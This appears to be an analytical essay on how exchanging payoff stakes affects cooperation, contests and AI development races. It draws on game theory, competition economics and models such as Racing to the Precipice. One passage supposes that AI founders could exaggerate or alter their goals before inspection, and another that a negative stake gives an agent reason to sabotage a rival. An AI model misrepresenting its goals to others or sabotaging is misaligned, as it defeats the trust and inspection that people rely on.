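Jackson and Wilkie suggest two remedies. The players could sign a contract that forbids further promises, or they could divide the total payoff from every outcome in fixed proportions. The second remedy is a reward exchange, in which each player gives up half if the proportions are equal. Both players then want the largest total, so neither gains by adding a promise. If they exchange only a quarter, their interests remain partly opposed, and one might still gain by paying the other to behave differently.

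A third party can also help. A player can commit to cooperating by promising the other a large sum if it defects, but with only two players, the other can cancel this by promising the same sum back. If the first player promises the sum to each of two others, either of them would have to pay back twice what it receives to cancel the commitment alone. This protection weakens if the other two can act together. For two players, a neutral party that holds deposits can play the same role as the third player.

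*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that players can cooperate in more cases when they take turns making promises than when they promise simultaneously, although Jackson and Wilkie think the order matters little. Contracts that require joint consent are more reliable than such promises. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, under the contracts they gave to language models, any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game can become an equilibrium. Players may still not reach that outcome, because a player who expects the others to reject a contract has nothing to gain by accepting it.

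Agents must also agree to share before they choose their moves. When Kölle and colleagues gave learning agents an option to share rewards, the agents that kept defecting needed each other's consent, but they chose whether to share at the same time as they chose their moves. If they had decided on sharing first, each would have lost 1 with an agreement and 2 without one, so agreeing could only have helped.

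### Exchanges between unequal agents

Exchanging equal percentage stakes transfers wealth to the poorer agent. If one agent earns 3 units and the other earns 1, exchanging 25% stakes leaves them with 2.5 and 1.5. The richer agent will refuse unless the exchange changes both agents' behaviour enough to make up for the half unit it loses.

The richer agent may refuse to exchange stakes even when the joint gain is large. Suppose the second firm in the quantity game has a unit cost 30 higher than the first firm's.

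| | Profit without stakes | Operating profit with quarter exchange | Payoff after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost firm | 2,500 | 3,078 | 2,369 |
| High-cost firm | 400 | 243 | 952 |

The exchange raises the firms' combined profit by 421, partly because it shifts production to the low-cost firm. But that firm loses 131 and would refuse without compensation. The high-cost firm gains 552, so both benefit if it pays the other a fixed sum between 131 and 552. The payment doesn't affect λ, because its size doesn't depend on what either firm does afterwards.

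If the poorer agent can't afford such a payment, it could offer a larger stake instead. In the example where the agents earn 3 units and 1, the poorer agent could give half of its earnings and the richer a sixth. Each would then transfer half a unit, leaving them with 3 and 1 as before. But their weights would be unequal, with a λ of 0.6 for the richer agent and one third for the poorer. Only an exchange of equal quarters gives both a λ of one third.

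They could also share only what each earns above an agreed baseline, which would leave both at λ = 1/3 without transferring existing wealth. Each would then have a reason to exaggerate what it would have earned without the deal. Private information of this kind can affect the type of deal rivals make. Battaggion and Cerasi (2025) model a partial stake as a possible outcome of an acquisition deal between two firms with different information.

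### Gains and losses outside the agreement

When two of three firms exchange 25% stakes in the quantity game, the partners together lose 37, their customers lose 377 and the third firm gains 276. Under price competition, all three firms gain and only customers lose.

Stakes can also attract or deter new competitors. Vives and Vravosinos find that overlapping ownership usually harms society as a whole, partly by deterring entry, but can help when each entrant would have to repeat a large fixed cost. Links between companies that discover new drugs could therefore help by avoiding duplicated research. Links involving makers of generic drugs are more likely to keep out cheap competitors without saving much.

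Some exchanges of stakes harm no third parties. The agents in Commons Harvest had no customers, so nobody paid higher prices when they left apples to regrow.

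## When does holding a stake differ from caring about the other's utility?

After a quarter exchange, the first agent receives 0.75r₁ + 0.25r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the resources that the two agents earn. Suppose it had changed its goals instead, giving its original utility function a weight of 0.75 and the other agent's a weight of 0.25. It would then maximise

0.75 × U₁ + 0.25 × U₂.

A stakeholder and an agent with these new goals make the same choices if four conditions hold:

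- Each agent's utility is proportional to the resources it can spend, so the millionth unit is worth as much as the first.
- The agents share out what they earn before either spends any of it.
- They agree on how likely every outcome is.
- The stakes stay the same whatever happens, and neither agent makes side deals that offset them.

Utility has no natural unit, so someone must also choose a scale for U₁ and U₂. If a unit of resources adds 1 to U₁ and 10 to U₂, the agent with new goals cares more about the other's resources than its own, while the stakeholder's λ is still one third. Stakes don't have this problem because resources are measured in a common unit.

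Even under these conditions, two stakeholders have a single objective, as a merged agent does, only if they exchange half of their earnings.

### What the other agent spends

Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI exchange quarter stakes. The paperclip AI now wants the thumbtack AI to gather as much matter as possible, because it will receive a quarter of it, but it has no use for thumbtacks. If the thumbtack AI turns 40 units of matter into 40 thumbtacks before the division, the paperclip AI loses 10 units of matter. An agent that gave thumbtacks a weight of one quarter would count them as a gain of 10. It might still prefer to make paperclips from the same matter, but it wouldn't regard the thumbtacks as waste. Like the paperclip AI, shareholders see a manager's private jet as a waste of the firm's money.

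Holding a stake also differs from caring about the other's utility when some of that utility doesn't show up in earnings. Suppose the first agent could pay 1 for a repair that the second values at 6 but that wouldn't raise the second's earnings. A stakeholder would refuse. An agent that put a weight of one third on the other's utility would pay, because a third of 6 is 2. Now suppose the second agent could earn an extra 4 by doing work it dislikes as much as losing 10. A stakeholder would be pleased, since it would receive 1 of the 4, but an agent that cared about the other's utility would want it to turn the work down.

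A stake may not even make an agent want its rival to be rich. Suppose the first agent dislikes what the second does with its resources, and counts each unit the second spends as a loss of d. When the second earns one more unit, the first receives a quarter of it and the second spends the rest, which is worth

0.25 − 0.75d

to the first. If d is one third, the stake exactly cancels the dislike and the first agent doesn't care how much the second earns. If d is one half, it still wants the second to earn less.

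The difference between a stake and a merger matters most for agents whose goals are about themselves. AIs with partly overlapping goals value some of each other's spending even without stakes, but a self-interested agent gets nothing from what another agent spends on itself, even if that agent is an exact copy.

Merging is also harder to define for agents that want things for themselves. An AI that wants paperclips can hand everything to a successor and shut down, because the successor can still make paperclips. If an agent that wants its own pleasure does this, it no longer exists to feel any. The successor would have to keep both original agents running and spend the resources on them, like a trustee. Copying an agent's goal word for word might not work either, because "maximise my pleasure" would then refer to the successor's pleasure. Exchanging stakes avoids this problem, since both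 agents continue to exist and spend their own shares.

### When extra resources are worth less

Suppose two agents exchange quarter stakes, and the first then chooses between two actions. Action X earns each agent 100, while action Y earns the first 160 and the second 1. Each agent's utility is the natural logarithm of what it holds, so both have diminishing returns.

| Action | Earnings | Holdings after the exchange | 0.75 and 0.25 weights on the logarithms of holdings |
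|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 4.61 |
| Y | 160 and 1 | 120.25 and 40.75 | 4.52 |

The first agent picks Y because 120.25 is more than 100. A merged agent that maximises the score in the last column picks X. If utility were proportional to holdings, both agents would pick Y.

The stakeholder and the merged agent disagree because the stakeholder adds up resources and then applies its own utility function to the sum, whereas the merged agent applies each founder's utility function before adding. To the stakeholder, a unit earned by the other is worth a third of a unit it earns itself, however poor the other is. To the merged agent, an extra unit in the second founder's hands is worth h₁/(3h₂) times as much as one in the first's, where h₁ and h₂ are their holdings. This ratio is one third when the founders hold equal amounts, but 0.98 when the first holds 120.25 and the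 second holds 40.75.

A merged agent that could also move resources between the founders would choose X and divide the 200 units into 150 and 50, which gives each founder more than Y does. Two separate agents need another deal to reach X. The second could pay the first anything between 20.25 and 59.25 to choose it.

Diminishing returns also give agents a reason to exchange stakes as insurance for themselves, even if they don't care about each other's welfare. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers with equal chances of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or 1. With logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000. By the same calculation, exchanging quarter stakes would be worth about 4,331 units to each, because the loser would still have about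 2,500. If their utility were proportional to resources, neither would gain from the exchange unless it also changed how they behaved.

### When the agents disagree about the odds

The standard argument for a weighted sum comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It assumes that every member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

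By the last assumption, the members' expected utilities determine the group's. When a coin flip decides between two options, each member's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the two, and so is the group's. Only a sum of the members' utilities with fixed weights, perhaps plus a constant, behaves this way. The indifference assumption alone allows a weight to be zero or negative, but Harsanyi gave stronger conditions that make every weight positive.

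The argument works only if everyone agrees on the odds. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who plan a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning. If both are 90% sure, each expects to gain 0.4 from the duel. But one will win and the other will die, so their utilities will add up to −4 either way. A merged agent that weighted their utilities equally would call off the duel, although both men want to fight.

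Gilboa and colleagues think a group has no reason to follow a unanimous preference that rests on contradictory beliefs. They require it to respect its members' shared indifference between options only when the members agree on the probability of each outcome. They prove that the group must then use a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs.

That is sensible for a government, but two agents deciding whether to merge will each judge the offer by their own beliefs. An agent that is sure it would win a fight won't merge into a successor that gives each side even odds. Dai's two AIs with the locked safe preferred to stay separate for the same reason.

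Agents with less definite beliefs also need those beliefs to overlap. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Danan and colleagues studied groups whose members each consider a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Such a group can follow unanimous preferences and take everyone's goals into account only if all the members' ranges share at least one set of probabilities.

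### Rewarding the better predictor

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what two players with different beliefs should want from a machine that acts for both of them. A policy for the machine is efficient if no other policy looks better to both players, each judging by their own beliefs. Critch proved that a machine with an efficient policy starts with some pair of weights, w₁ and w₂, and after observing o always chooses the action that maximises

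w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂].

P₁(o) is the probability the first player gave to what the machine has observed, taking the machine's actions as given. E₁[U₁] is the utility the first player would now expect from the action. The machine therefore evaluates the action for each player using that player's own beliefs, and it gives more weight to whichever player better predicted the observations. If the players have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

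In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27.

With equal starting weights, seeing red raises Alice's weight to 0.9 and lowers Bob's to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and dividing it scores 20. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy, because it would give someone the whole cake only if that person's weight were at least two thirds, and Alice's and Bob's weights can't both be that high.

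Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and placed it on a grid representing a frozen lake. One player wanted it to reach the first of two goals and believed every move would work as intended. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed the ice was slippery enough that one move in five would fail.

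When every move worked, the agent started towards the second goal, then turned towards the first goal after eight successful moves in a row. The player who believed the ice was slippery had given such a run a probability of only 17%. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed, and the weight of the player who had ruled out failed moves fell to zero at once.

Desai and colleagues also calculated the losing player's expected reward at each step. It dropped sharply once the agent changed course, or immediately on the slippery ice. They point out that a player in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, even though the deal looked good to both players at the start.

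Critch also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought Bob had seen something she hadn't, she would move towards his view and have less reason to bet. Players might also misreport their beliefs to get a better deal, a problem Critch leaves open. The theorem also doesn't determine which starting weights are fair, since even a machine that serves only Alice is efficient.

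### Fixed stakes and conditional claims

A quarter stake gives its holder the same fraction whatever colour the cake is, so Alice and Bob would still want to bet on the colour after exchanging stakes. They could bet through a second contract that gives the whole cake to whoever is right. Two separate agents with suitable contracts can therefore match Critch's robot, but a merged agent with fixed weights can't.

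Agents that agree on the odds may also want conditional claims if they differ in how much they dislike risk. Forethought suggests that people who value resources linearly could insure people who don't. Suppose two agents will jointly earn either 600 or 1,400, with equal chances. The first has linear utility and the second logarithmic. If they split everything equally, each gets 300 or 700. The first values this at 500, but the second would accept a guaranteed 458 instead. If the second gets a guaranteed 480 and the first takes the rest, the first expects 520 and both are better off. A merged agent maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would also give the second agent a fixed amount, as long as the joint earnings could cover it.

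But insurance weakens the second agent's incentives. It would receive half of every extra unit the two earn under an equal split, but with a guaranteed 480 it gains nothing by working harder or by avoiding harm to the first. A merged agent makes all the decisions, so it can insure one founder without giving anyone a reason to work less.

Side deals can also cancel the effect of an existing stake. An agent that dislikes risk might sell the income from its quarter of the rival to an outsider for a fixed sum. It would still hold the stake on paper, but its λ would be zero. An agent that bet heavily enough on its rival's failure would have a negative λ and a reason to sabotage it. The bet on the cake doesn't carry this risk because neither Alice nor Bob can affect what the robot sees.

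### Same payoff, separate decisions

Two agents with a λ of 1 want the same thing, but they still have to choose separately. Suppose two hunters can each hunt a stag or a hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 3 from hunting a hare whatever the other does, and nothing from hunting the stag alone. Even if they split everything equally, each will hunt hares if it expects the other to, because switching to the stag alone would cut their total from 6 to 3. No exchange can rule out this outcome, unlike in the stag hunt that Willis and colleagues studied, where a lone cooperator still raised the total.

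Holding stakes in each other makes it less risky for the hunters to trust each other. Without stakes, a hunter needs to be at least 75% sure that the other will hunt the stag before it is worth hunting. After a quarter exchange the threshold is 56%, and with an equal split it is 37.5%. A merged agent that controlled both hunters would not face this uncertainty and would send them both after the stag.

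Agents with the same goal may also know different things. Suppose two agents that split all profits and losses equally receive an order worth 10. Each could fill it at a cost of either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and knows only its own cost. A merged agent would know both costs, use the cheaper option and earn 6.5 on average. If the two can't communicate, they do best when each fills the order whenever its own cost is 2. Their combined profit then averages 5.5, because a quarter of the time they both fill the order and a quarter of the time neither does.

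They could solve this by telling each other their costs. Neither has a reason to lie if λ is 1, but one might if λ is one third. Suppose each receives half of the order's value before the exchange, the agent that reports the lower cost fills the order, and a coin flip settles ties. If an agent whose cost is 2 expects the other to be honest, it does slightly better by reporting 8, because the other is then more likely to fill the order.

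A moderate stake can create a bad equilibrium that selfish agents would avoid. Suppose two agents use an old file format and can each switch to a better one. An agent that switches alone gains a little, but the other agent can no longer read the switcher's files.

| Choices | Payoffs without stakes | Payoffs after exchanging quarter stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both switch | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| One switches | 3 for the one that switches, −2 for the other | 1.75 for the one that switches, −0.75 for the other |
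| Neither switches | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

Without stakes, each agent is better off switching whatever the other does, so both switch and get 5 each. After they exchange stakes, an agent that switches alone shares in the harm it causes, and its payoff drops from 2 to 1.75. Both may therefore keep the old format to avoid hurting each other.

Computer scientists have found a similar effect in congestion games, in which players choose routes or machines that slow down as more players use them. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) report a result by Caragiannis and co-authors for games in which delays grow in proportion to use. When every player puts a weight λ on each of the others' delays, the total delay in the worst equilibrium can be up to (5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ) times the lowest possible. Chen and colleagues show that in the best equilibrium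 it is at most 2/(1 + λ) times the lowest possible.

| λ | Worst equilibrium, at most | Best equilibrium, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times the lowest cost | 2 times |
| 1/3 | 2.71 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 3 times | 1 times |

Caring about others can improve the best equilibrium while allowing a worse one. Players who care about others reject some changes that selfish players would make, so they can get stuck in a bad arrangement. These limits cover all games of this type, and particular games may improve. For example, if every player has the same options and uses only one machine, the limit for the worst equilibrium falls from 1.33 times the lowest cost at λ = 0 to 1.2 at λ = 1/3 and to 1 at λ = 1.

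Caring about others can also do harm when only some agents do it. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, considers road traffic in which some cars choose routes to reduce everyone's delay and the rest choose routes to reduce their own. The worst-case harm from the altruistic cars is greatest when they make up half of the traffic, and it disappears as their share approaches 0% or 100%. A merged agent that routed every car could avoid the problem.

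### Should a merged agent maximise a weighted sum?

If the founders agree on the odds and can use random choices, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. This is the main argument for building a merged agent that maximises such a sum, since an agent with an inefficient policy would pass up a change that both founders wanted. Critics reply that a weighted sum can be unfair and requires the founders to know too much about each other.

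When the founders' utilities are proportional to resources, a weighted sum tends to give everything to one of them, though they might not mind. Suppose they own 100 units of matter, and one wants paperclips while the other wants thumbtacks. One of the two objects will turn out to be easier to make, at two per unit of matter instead of one, and each is equally likely to be the easier one. If the founders split the matter, each expects 75 of the objects it wants. If they merge into an agent that weights them equally and makes only the easier object, each has an even chance of getting 200 and so expects 100. But the deal is fragile. If one founder's weight is more than twice the other's, that founder gets everything whichever object is easier to make, and a founder that ends up with nothing has a strong reason to break the agreement.

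A merged agent could instead try to be fair by maximising the product of the founders' expected utilities, which is low if either does badly. Suppose there are three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | First founder's utility | Second founder's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 10 |

Offered A or B, this agent picks B, because the product of the founders' utilities is 4 under B and 3 under A. Suppose there is an 80% chance that C will happen, and the agent has to decide in advance what to do if it doesn't. Planning on A gives the founders expected utilities of 1.4 and 8.2, with a product of 11.5. Planning on B gives them 1 and 8.8, with a product of 8.8, so the agent now picks A. The second founder already has a good chance of C, so it seems fair to give the first its preferred option if C doesn't happen.

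This reversal breaks the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, which holds that adding the same chance of C to both options shouldn't change which is better. Defenders of the axiom warn that others could exploit an agent that breaks it. If C doesn't happen, the agent might reconsider A and B and pay to switch to B. It can avoid this by sticking to its plan. *On The Independence Axiom* argues more generally that dropping the axiom doesn't make an agent irrational or exploitable, and that the agents least inclined to revise their own decision rules may be ones that violate it.

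The founders may not need to break the axiom to be fair. An agent that maximizes an ordinary weighted sum, with a weight of 0.7 for the first founder and 0.3 for the second, would also choose C when it is available and A over B when it isn't. To make the outcome fair, the founders could bargain over the weights with the chance of C in mind, then build a standard agent that keeps those weights. Similarly, they could toss a coin between two goals before building an agent to pursue the winning one.

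This works only if the founders can foresee the important choices. Weights that seem fair for the cases they discussed might be bad for one of them in a case they never considered, and by then that founder might no longer have separate power to object.

The founders also need to know each other's real goals. Each could gain by exaggerating how much it cares about something, or even by changing itself to care that much before the other inspects it. This problem doesn't arise when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses, because neither has to know what the other wants. AIs might develop ways to prove their goals, but if an AI is a neural network without an explicit utility function, its founders' goals can't simply be put into a formula.

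Exchanging stakes takes much less knowledge, since the agents only have to measure each other's resources. Each then decides how to spend its own share, including in situations neither foresaw. But unless they make a separate deal, the agents miss gains that depend on caring what the other wants, like the repair that cost one agent 1 and was worth 6 to the other.

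## Do stakes slow a race or a fight?

In a war, a lawsuit or a patent race, each side spends resources competing for a prize that only one of them can win. The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI were trying to avoid this waste with their value handshake. Stakes can also reduce it, because an agent with a claim on its rival's winnings loses less if the rival wins, but a stake in the wrong thing can make the fight fiercer.

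### Paying for a chance to win

The simplest model treats a fight as a lottery. Two sides spend x₁ and x₂ to win a prize worth V, and neither gets its spending back. The first side wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), so it expects

V × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁.

If both sides spend x, one more unit of spending raises a side's chance of winning by 1/(4x). For a prize worth V, that extra unit is worth spending until x reaches V/4. If the prize is worth 120, each side spends 30, so together they spend half its value.

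Now suppose each side puts a weight λ on the other's net payoff (winnings minus spending). Winning gives a side V but deprives its rival of V, so winning is worth only (1 − λ)V to it. Each side then spends (1 − λ)V/4, which is V/6 after a quarter exchange, where λ = 1/3.

The two sides could instead share only the prize, with the winner giving the loser a quarter of it and each side paying all its own costs. The winner would get 3/4 of V and the loser 1/4, a difference of V/2, so each would spend V/8. This is less than under the full exchange because each side no longer passes a quarter of its costs to the other.

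| Arrangement, for a prize of 120 | Each side spends | Each side expects |
|---|---|---|
| No stakes | 30 | 30 |
| Quarter exchange of net payoffs | 20 | 40 |
| Quarter exchange of the prize only | 15 | 45 |
| Full merger | 0 | 60 |

Exchanging full quarter stakes captures a third of the gain from merging, compared with 64% when two firms chose quantities. In this kind of fight, spending falls in proportion to λ, so the first small stakes have no outsized effect.

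However, outsiders are less of a problem here than they were in the quantity game. If three sides fight over the prize of 120, each expects 13.3. If two of them each give the other a quarter of their net payoff, they expect 14.4 each and the third expects 19.2. The third side would do better still by joining, because all three would expect 22.2 if each gave a fifth of its net payoff to each of the others.

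Buying a one-sided stake is still a bad deal if the buyer pays full value for it. When one of two rivals acquires a quarter of the other's net payoff, it spends 22 instead of 30, while the other still spends about 29. The buyer's own expected payoff falls slightly, from 30 to 29.4, and the other's rises from 30 to 39.2.

### When the highest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, whoever spends the most wins for certain, and the losers still pay. Konrad's *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions* (2005) uses this model to describe advertising battles, architecture competitions and markets that end up with a single supplier. Bidders have to be unpredictable, because a rival could beat any bid it foresaw by spending slightly more.

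If two bidders both value the prize at 120, each spends 60 on average, so their combined spending uses up the prize's whole value. After they exchange quarter stakes in each other, they bid as if the prize were worth 80, spend 40 each on average, and keep 20 each.

The results are less simple when the bidders are unequal. Suppose a strong firm values the prize at 100, a weaker firm values it at 95, and a third firm values it at 40 and never bids. Without stakes, the strong firm earns 5 on average, the difference between its value and its closest rival's, and the weaker firm earns nothing. The table shows the effects of one-sided stakes, using the bidding strategies from Konrad's model. Profits exclude income from the stake.

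| Stake | Strong firm's profit | Weaker firm's profit | Total spending | Chance the strong firm wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 92.6 | 53% |
| Strong firm owns 4% of the weaker | 3.1 | 0 | 94.4 | 51% |
| Strong firm owns 25% of the weaker | 9.5 | 18.8 | 68.7 | 40% |
| Weaker firm owns 25% of the strong | 30 | 8.8 | 59.5 | 65% |

(Konrad states that the holder of a 25% stake in these cases makes no operating profit of its own, but the strategies given in the same paper imply the figures above.)

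The 4% stake makes the strong firm slightly less keen to win, so the weaker firm stays out of the bidding less often and total spending rises. Spending is low in an uneven contest because the weaker bidder often gives up, and a stake can make the contest more even. *Competitive effect of cross-shareholdings in all-pay auctions with complete information* (Fu and Lu, 2013) shows that the same can happen when two unequal bidders own shares in each other. By contrast, *The all-pay auction with cross-shareholdings* (2007) finds that mutual stakes reduce competition in a model where the bidders have different information.

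If the strong firm owns 25% of its rival, winning means giving up a quarter of the 95 that the prize is worth to the rival, so the strong firm bids as though the prize were worth 76. Both firms gain, but the prize now usually goes to the weaker firm, which values it less. If the weaker firm owns the stake instead, the gap between the values they bid on widens, spending falls further and the prize goes more often to the strong firm. Konrad therefore suggests that competition authorities treat a stake in a stronger rival differently from a stake in a weaker one.

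A large enough stake in a rival can make the strongest firm give up. Suppose three firms value the prize at 100, 98 and 80, and the first owns 40% of the second. The first firm does best not to bid, because the second then earns 18 from its contest with the third, and the first firm's share of that is 7.2. It would have earned only 2 by fighting. But the third firm, which values the prize least, now has a 41% chance of winning it. The first firm gains from buying the stake only if it pays less than 5.2, the difference between the two earnings, even though the stake will pay 7.2.

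### Owning part of what is for sale

A stake in the asset that two sides are fighting over has the opposite effect on its holder. Investors who plan to take over a company often buy some of its shares first, called a toehold. In *Toeholds and Takeovers*, Bulow, Huang and Klemperer (1998) cite data on 1,353 takeover attempts in which about half of the initial bidders had a toehold. They explain that every price such a bidder offers is both a bid for the remaining shares and an asking price for the shares it already has.

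Suppose two bidders compete in an auction in which the price rises until one drops out. Each knows what the company is worth to itself, and the two values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bidder with no toehold should stay in until the price reaches its value. But if a bidder with value v already owns a fraction θ, dropping out at price b earns it θb, so it has a reason to push the price up before it leaves. Its expected payoff is

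∫₀ᵇ (v − (1 − θ)p) dp + (1 − b)θb,

where the integral covers the cases in which the rival drops out first, at price p. This is highest at

b = (v + θ)/(1 + θ).

A bidder that owns a quarter of the company and values the whole at 0.5 therefore stays in until the price reaches 0.6. If the rival drops out at 0.58, the bidder must pay more for the other three quarters than they are worth to it. *Initial shareholdings and overbidding in takeover contests* (Burkart, 1995) shows that a part-owner's best strategy in such auctions is to bid above its own value, even though the company may go to the bidder that values it less and the winner may lose money.

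If the bidder instead owned a quarter of the rival bidder, it would want the rival to win cheaply. The same calculation then gives

b = (v − θ)/(1 − θ)

for values above θ. A bidder with a value of 0.5 would drop out at 0.33. So a quarter stake can raise its highest bid from 0.5 to 0.6 or lower it to 0.33, depending on whether it is a claim on the company for sale or on the other buyer. To predict how a stake will affect a fight, one has to ask what it is a claim on.

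Toeholds have a much larger effect when the company is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows exactly how much. The winner of such an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the value most (the winner's curse). A bidder with a toehold bids high anyway, so a rival who outbids one is less likely to be getting a bargain. Bidders without toeholds therefore become more cautious, which makes it safer for the toeholder to bid even higher.

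In Bulow and colleagues' model, the bidders' chances of winning are proportional to their toeholds, however small these are. A bidder that already owns 5% of the target would beat one that owns 1% five times out of six. Bulow and colleagues regard the size of this effect as exaggerated, since real companies are never worth exactly the same to every buyer, but they think the direction is right. A bidder with a toehold bids more, but the price can still fall because its opponent gives up sooner. The target's directors can respond by asking for sealed bids, or by selling some shares cheaply to the bidder with the smaller toehold.

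### Races to innovate

In a race to innovate, a stake changes how much a firm wants to win and how much it can earn by winning. Shelegia and Spiegel (2024), in *Horizontal Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation*, separate these effects in a model with two firms that sell identical products and compete on price. Each firm first decides how much to invest in a project that would cut its costs. It makes a profit from its own sales only if its project succeeds and its rival's fails. If both succeed or both fail, their costs are equal and price competition eliminates their profits. If only the rival succeeds, the rival serves the whole market.

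The cannibalisation effect discourages investment because a firm that succeeds ruins its rival's chance of being the only innovator, and a firm with a stake in that rival counts part of the loss as its own. The price effect encourages investment because a losing firm that owns part of the winner has less reason to undercut the winner's price, which makes winning more profitable.

Suppose a single buyer will pay up to 100, each firm's cost is 60, and a successful project cuts the cost to zero. A firm must spend 90p² to succeed with probability p.

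| Stakes | First firm's chance of success | Second firm's chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| First firm owns a third of the second | 11% | 44% | 51% |
| Each firm owns a third of the other | 30% | 30% | 51% |

The mutual stakes give both firms a λ of one third, and both invest more. But the buyer is worse off, because a sole innovator can now charge 90 instead of 60, and the average price rises from 56 to 67. Once the firms own more than 40% of each other, a sole innovator charges the full 100, so larger stakes have no further effect on price, and investment starts to fall.

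Owners have another reason to support research when rivals can learn from it, because a firm with stakes in its competitors shares in what they gain. An independent firm ignores knowledge that leaks to competitors or treats it as a loss. López and Vives (2019), as summarised by Shelegia and Spiegel, studied firms that choose how much to produce and invest in lowering their costs, and found three outcomes as ownership links grow.

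| How much knowledge leaks to rivals | Research | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A little | Falls | Falls |
| A moderate amount | Rises | Falls |
| A lot | Rises | Rises |

This holds unless demand is too convex. A firm with a large stake in a less efficient rival may even give it technology deliberately, as Ghosh and Morita (2017) showed.

Evidence from patents fits this pattern but is not settled. Antón and colleagues found that American companies with more common ownership produced fewer highly cited patents where their products were close substitutes, and more where technology spread easily between them. Lewellen and Lowry (2021) studied mergers between financial institutions, which raised common ownership for years, and found no significant effect on research spending. When the European Commission reviewed the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont in 2017, it argued that large common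 shareholders were likely to reduce the benefits of competition in innovation.

### Racing to build AI

More research can be worse if it makes a disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

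A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success. The weight on a rival's success, 1 − e, corresponds to λ, so a quarter exchange between two teams that care only about their own income lowers e from 1 to two thirds.

Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each such win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it wins with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it bears an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain equals the loss at

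s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. The table applies the model to two teams with µ = 1, and includes two other cases that Armstrong and colleagues analyse.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, no stakes | Risk after a quarter exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 25% |
| Only their own | 67% | 60% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 52% |

A quarter exchange halves the risk, but this result depends on the teams not knowing how capable they are. A team that knows it is behind has more to gain by cutting corners. The result also depends on the number of teams. If there are five teams that know nobody's capability and each gives up a quarter, each team puts a weight of only one twelfth on each rival, and the risk falls from 80% to 78%.

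These figures also assume that teams start with the highest enmity. Most people would much prefer a competitor's safe AI to a catastrophe, so their e is already below 1. With two teams and µ = 1, teams with an e of one half already choose complete safety when nobody's capability is known, so a stake would add nothing. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss stakes, but they suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

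A newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), covers speed instead of precautions. In it, AI companies go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning the commercial prize at its rivals' expense, and it bears only part of the extra danger, since a catastrophe would destroy every company's value. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that was jointly best for them, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

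Each company in the model accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the accumulated hazard by more than some hurdle. The hurdle for a racing company is

Nr + K,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, and K is the pull of the contest, 7.5% a month in the scenario. With three companies the hurdle is about 8.3%. Under a common rule it is just r.

Gan doesn't model stakes either, but they are easy to add. If each company puts weight λ on the net payoff of every other, taking the prize from a rival is worth less, and a catastrophe also destroys the company's claims on the others. The hurdle becomes

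(Nr + (1 − λ)K)/(1 + (N − 1)λ).

At λ = 1 the hurdle equals r, as under the common rule. If each company gave a fifth of its payoff to each of the others, λ would be one third and the hurdle would be about 3.5%, less than half the original. In other versions of the scenario, Gan calculates a risk of 33% at a hurdle of 2.75% and 49% at 4.5%, so stakes of this size would put the risk between the two.

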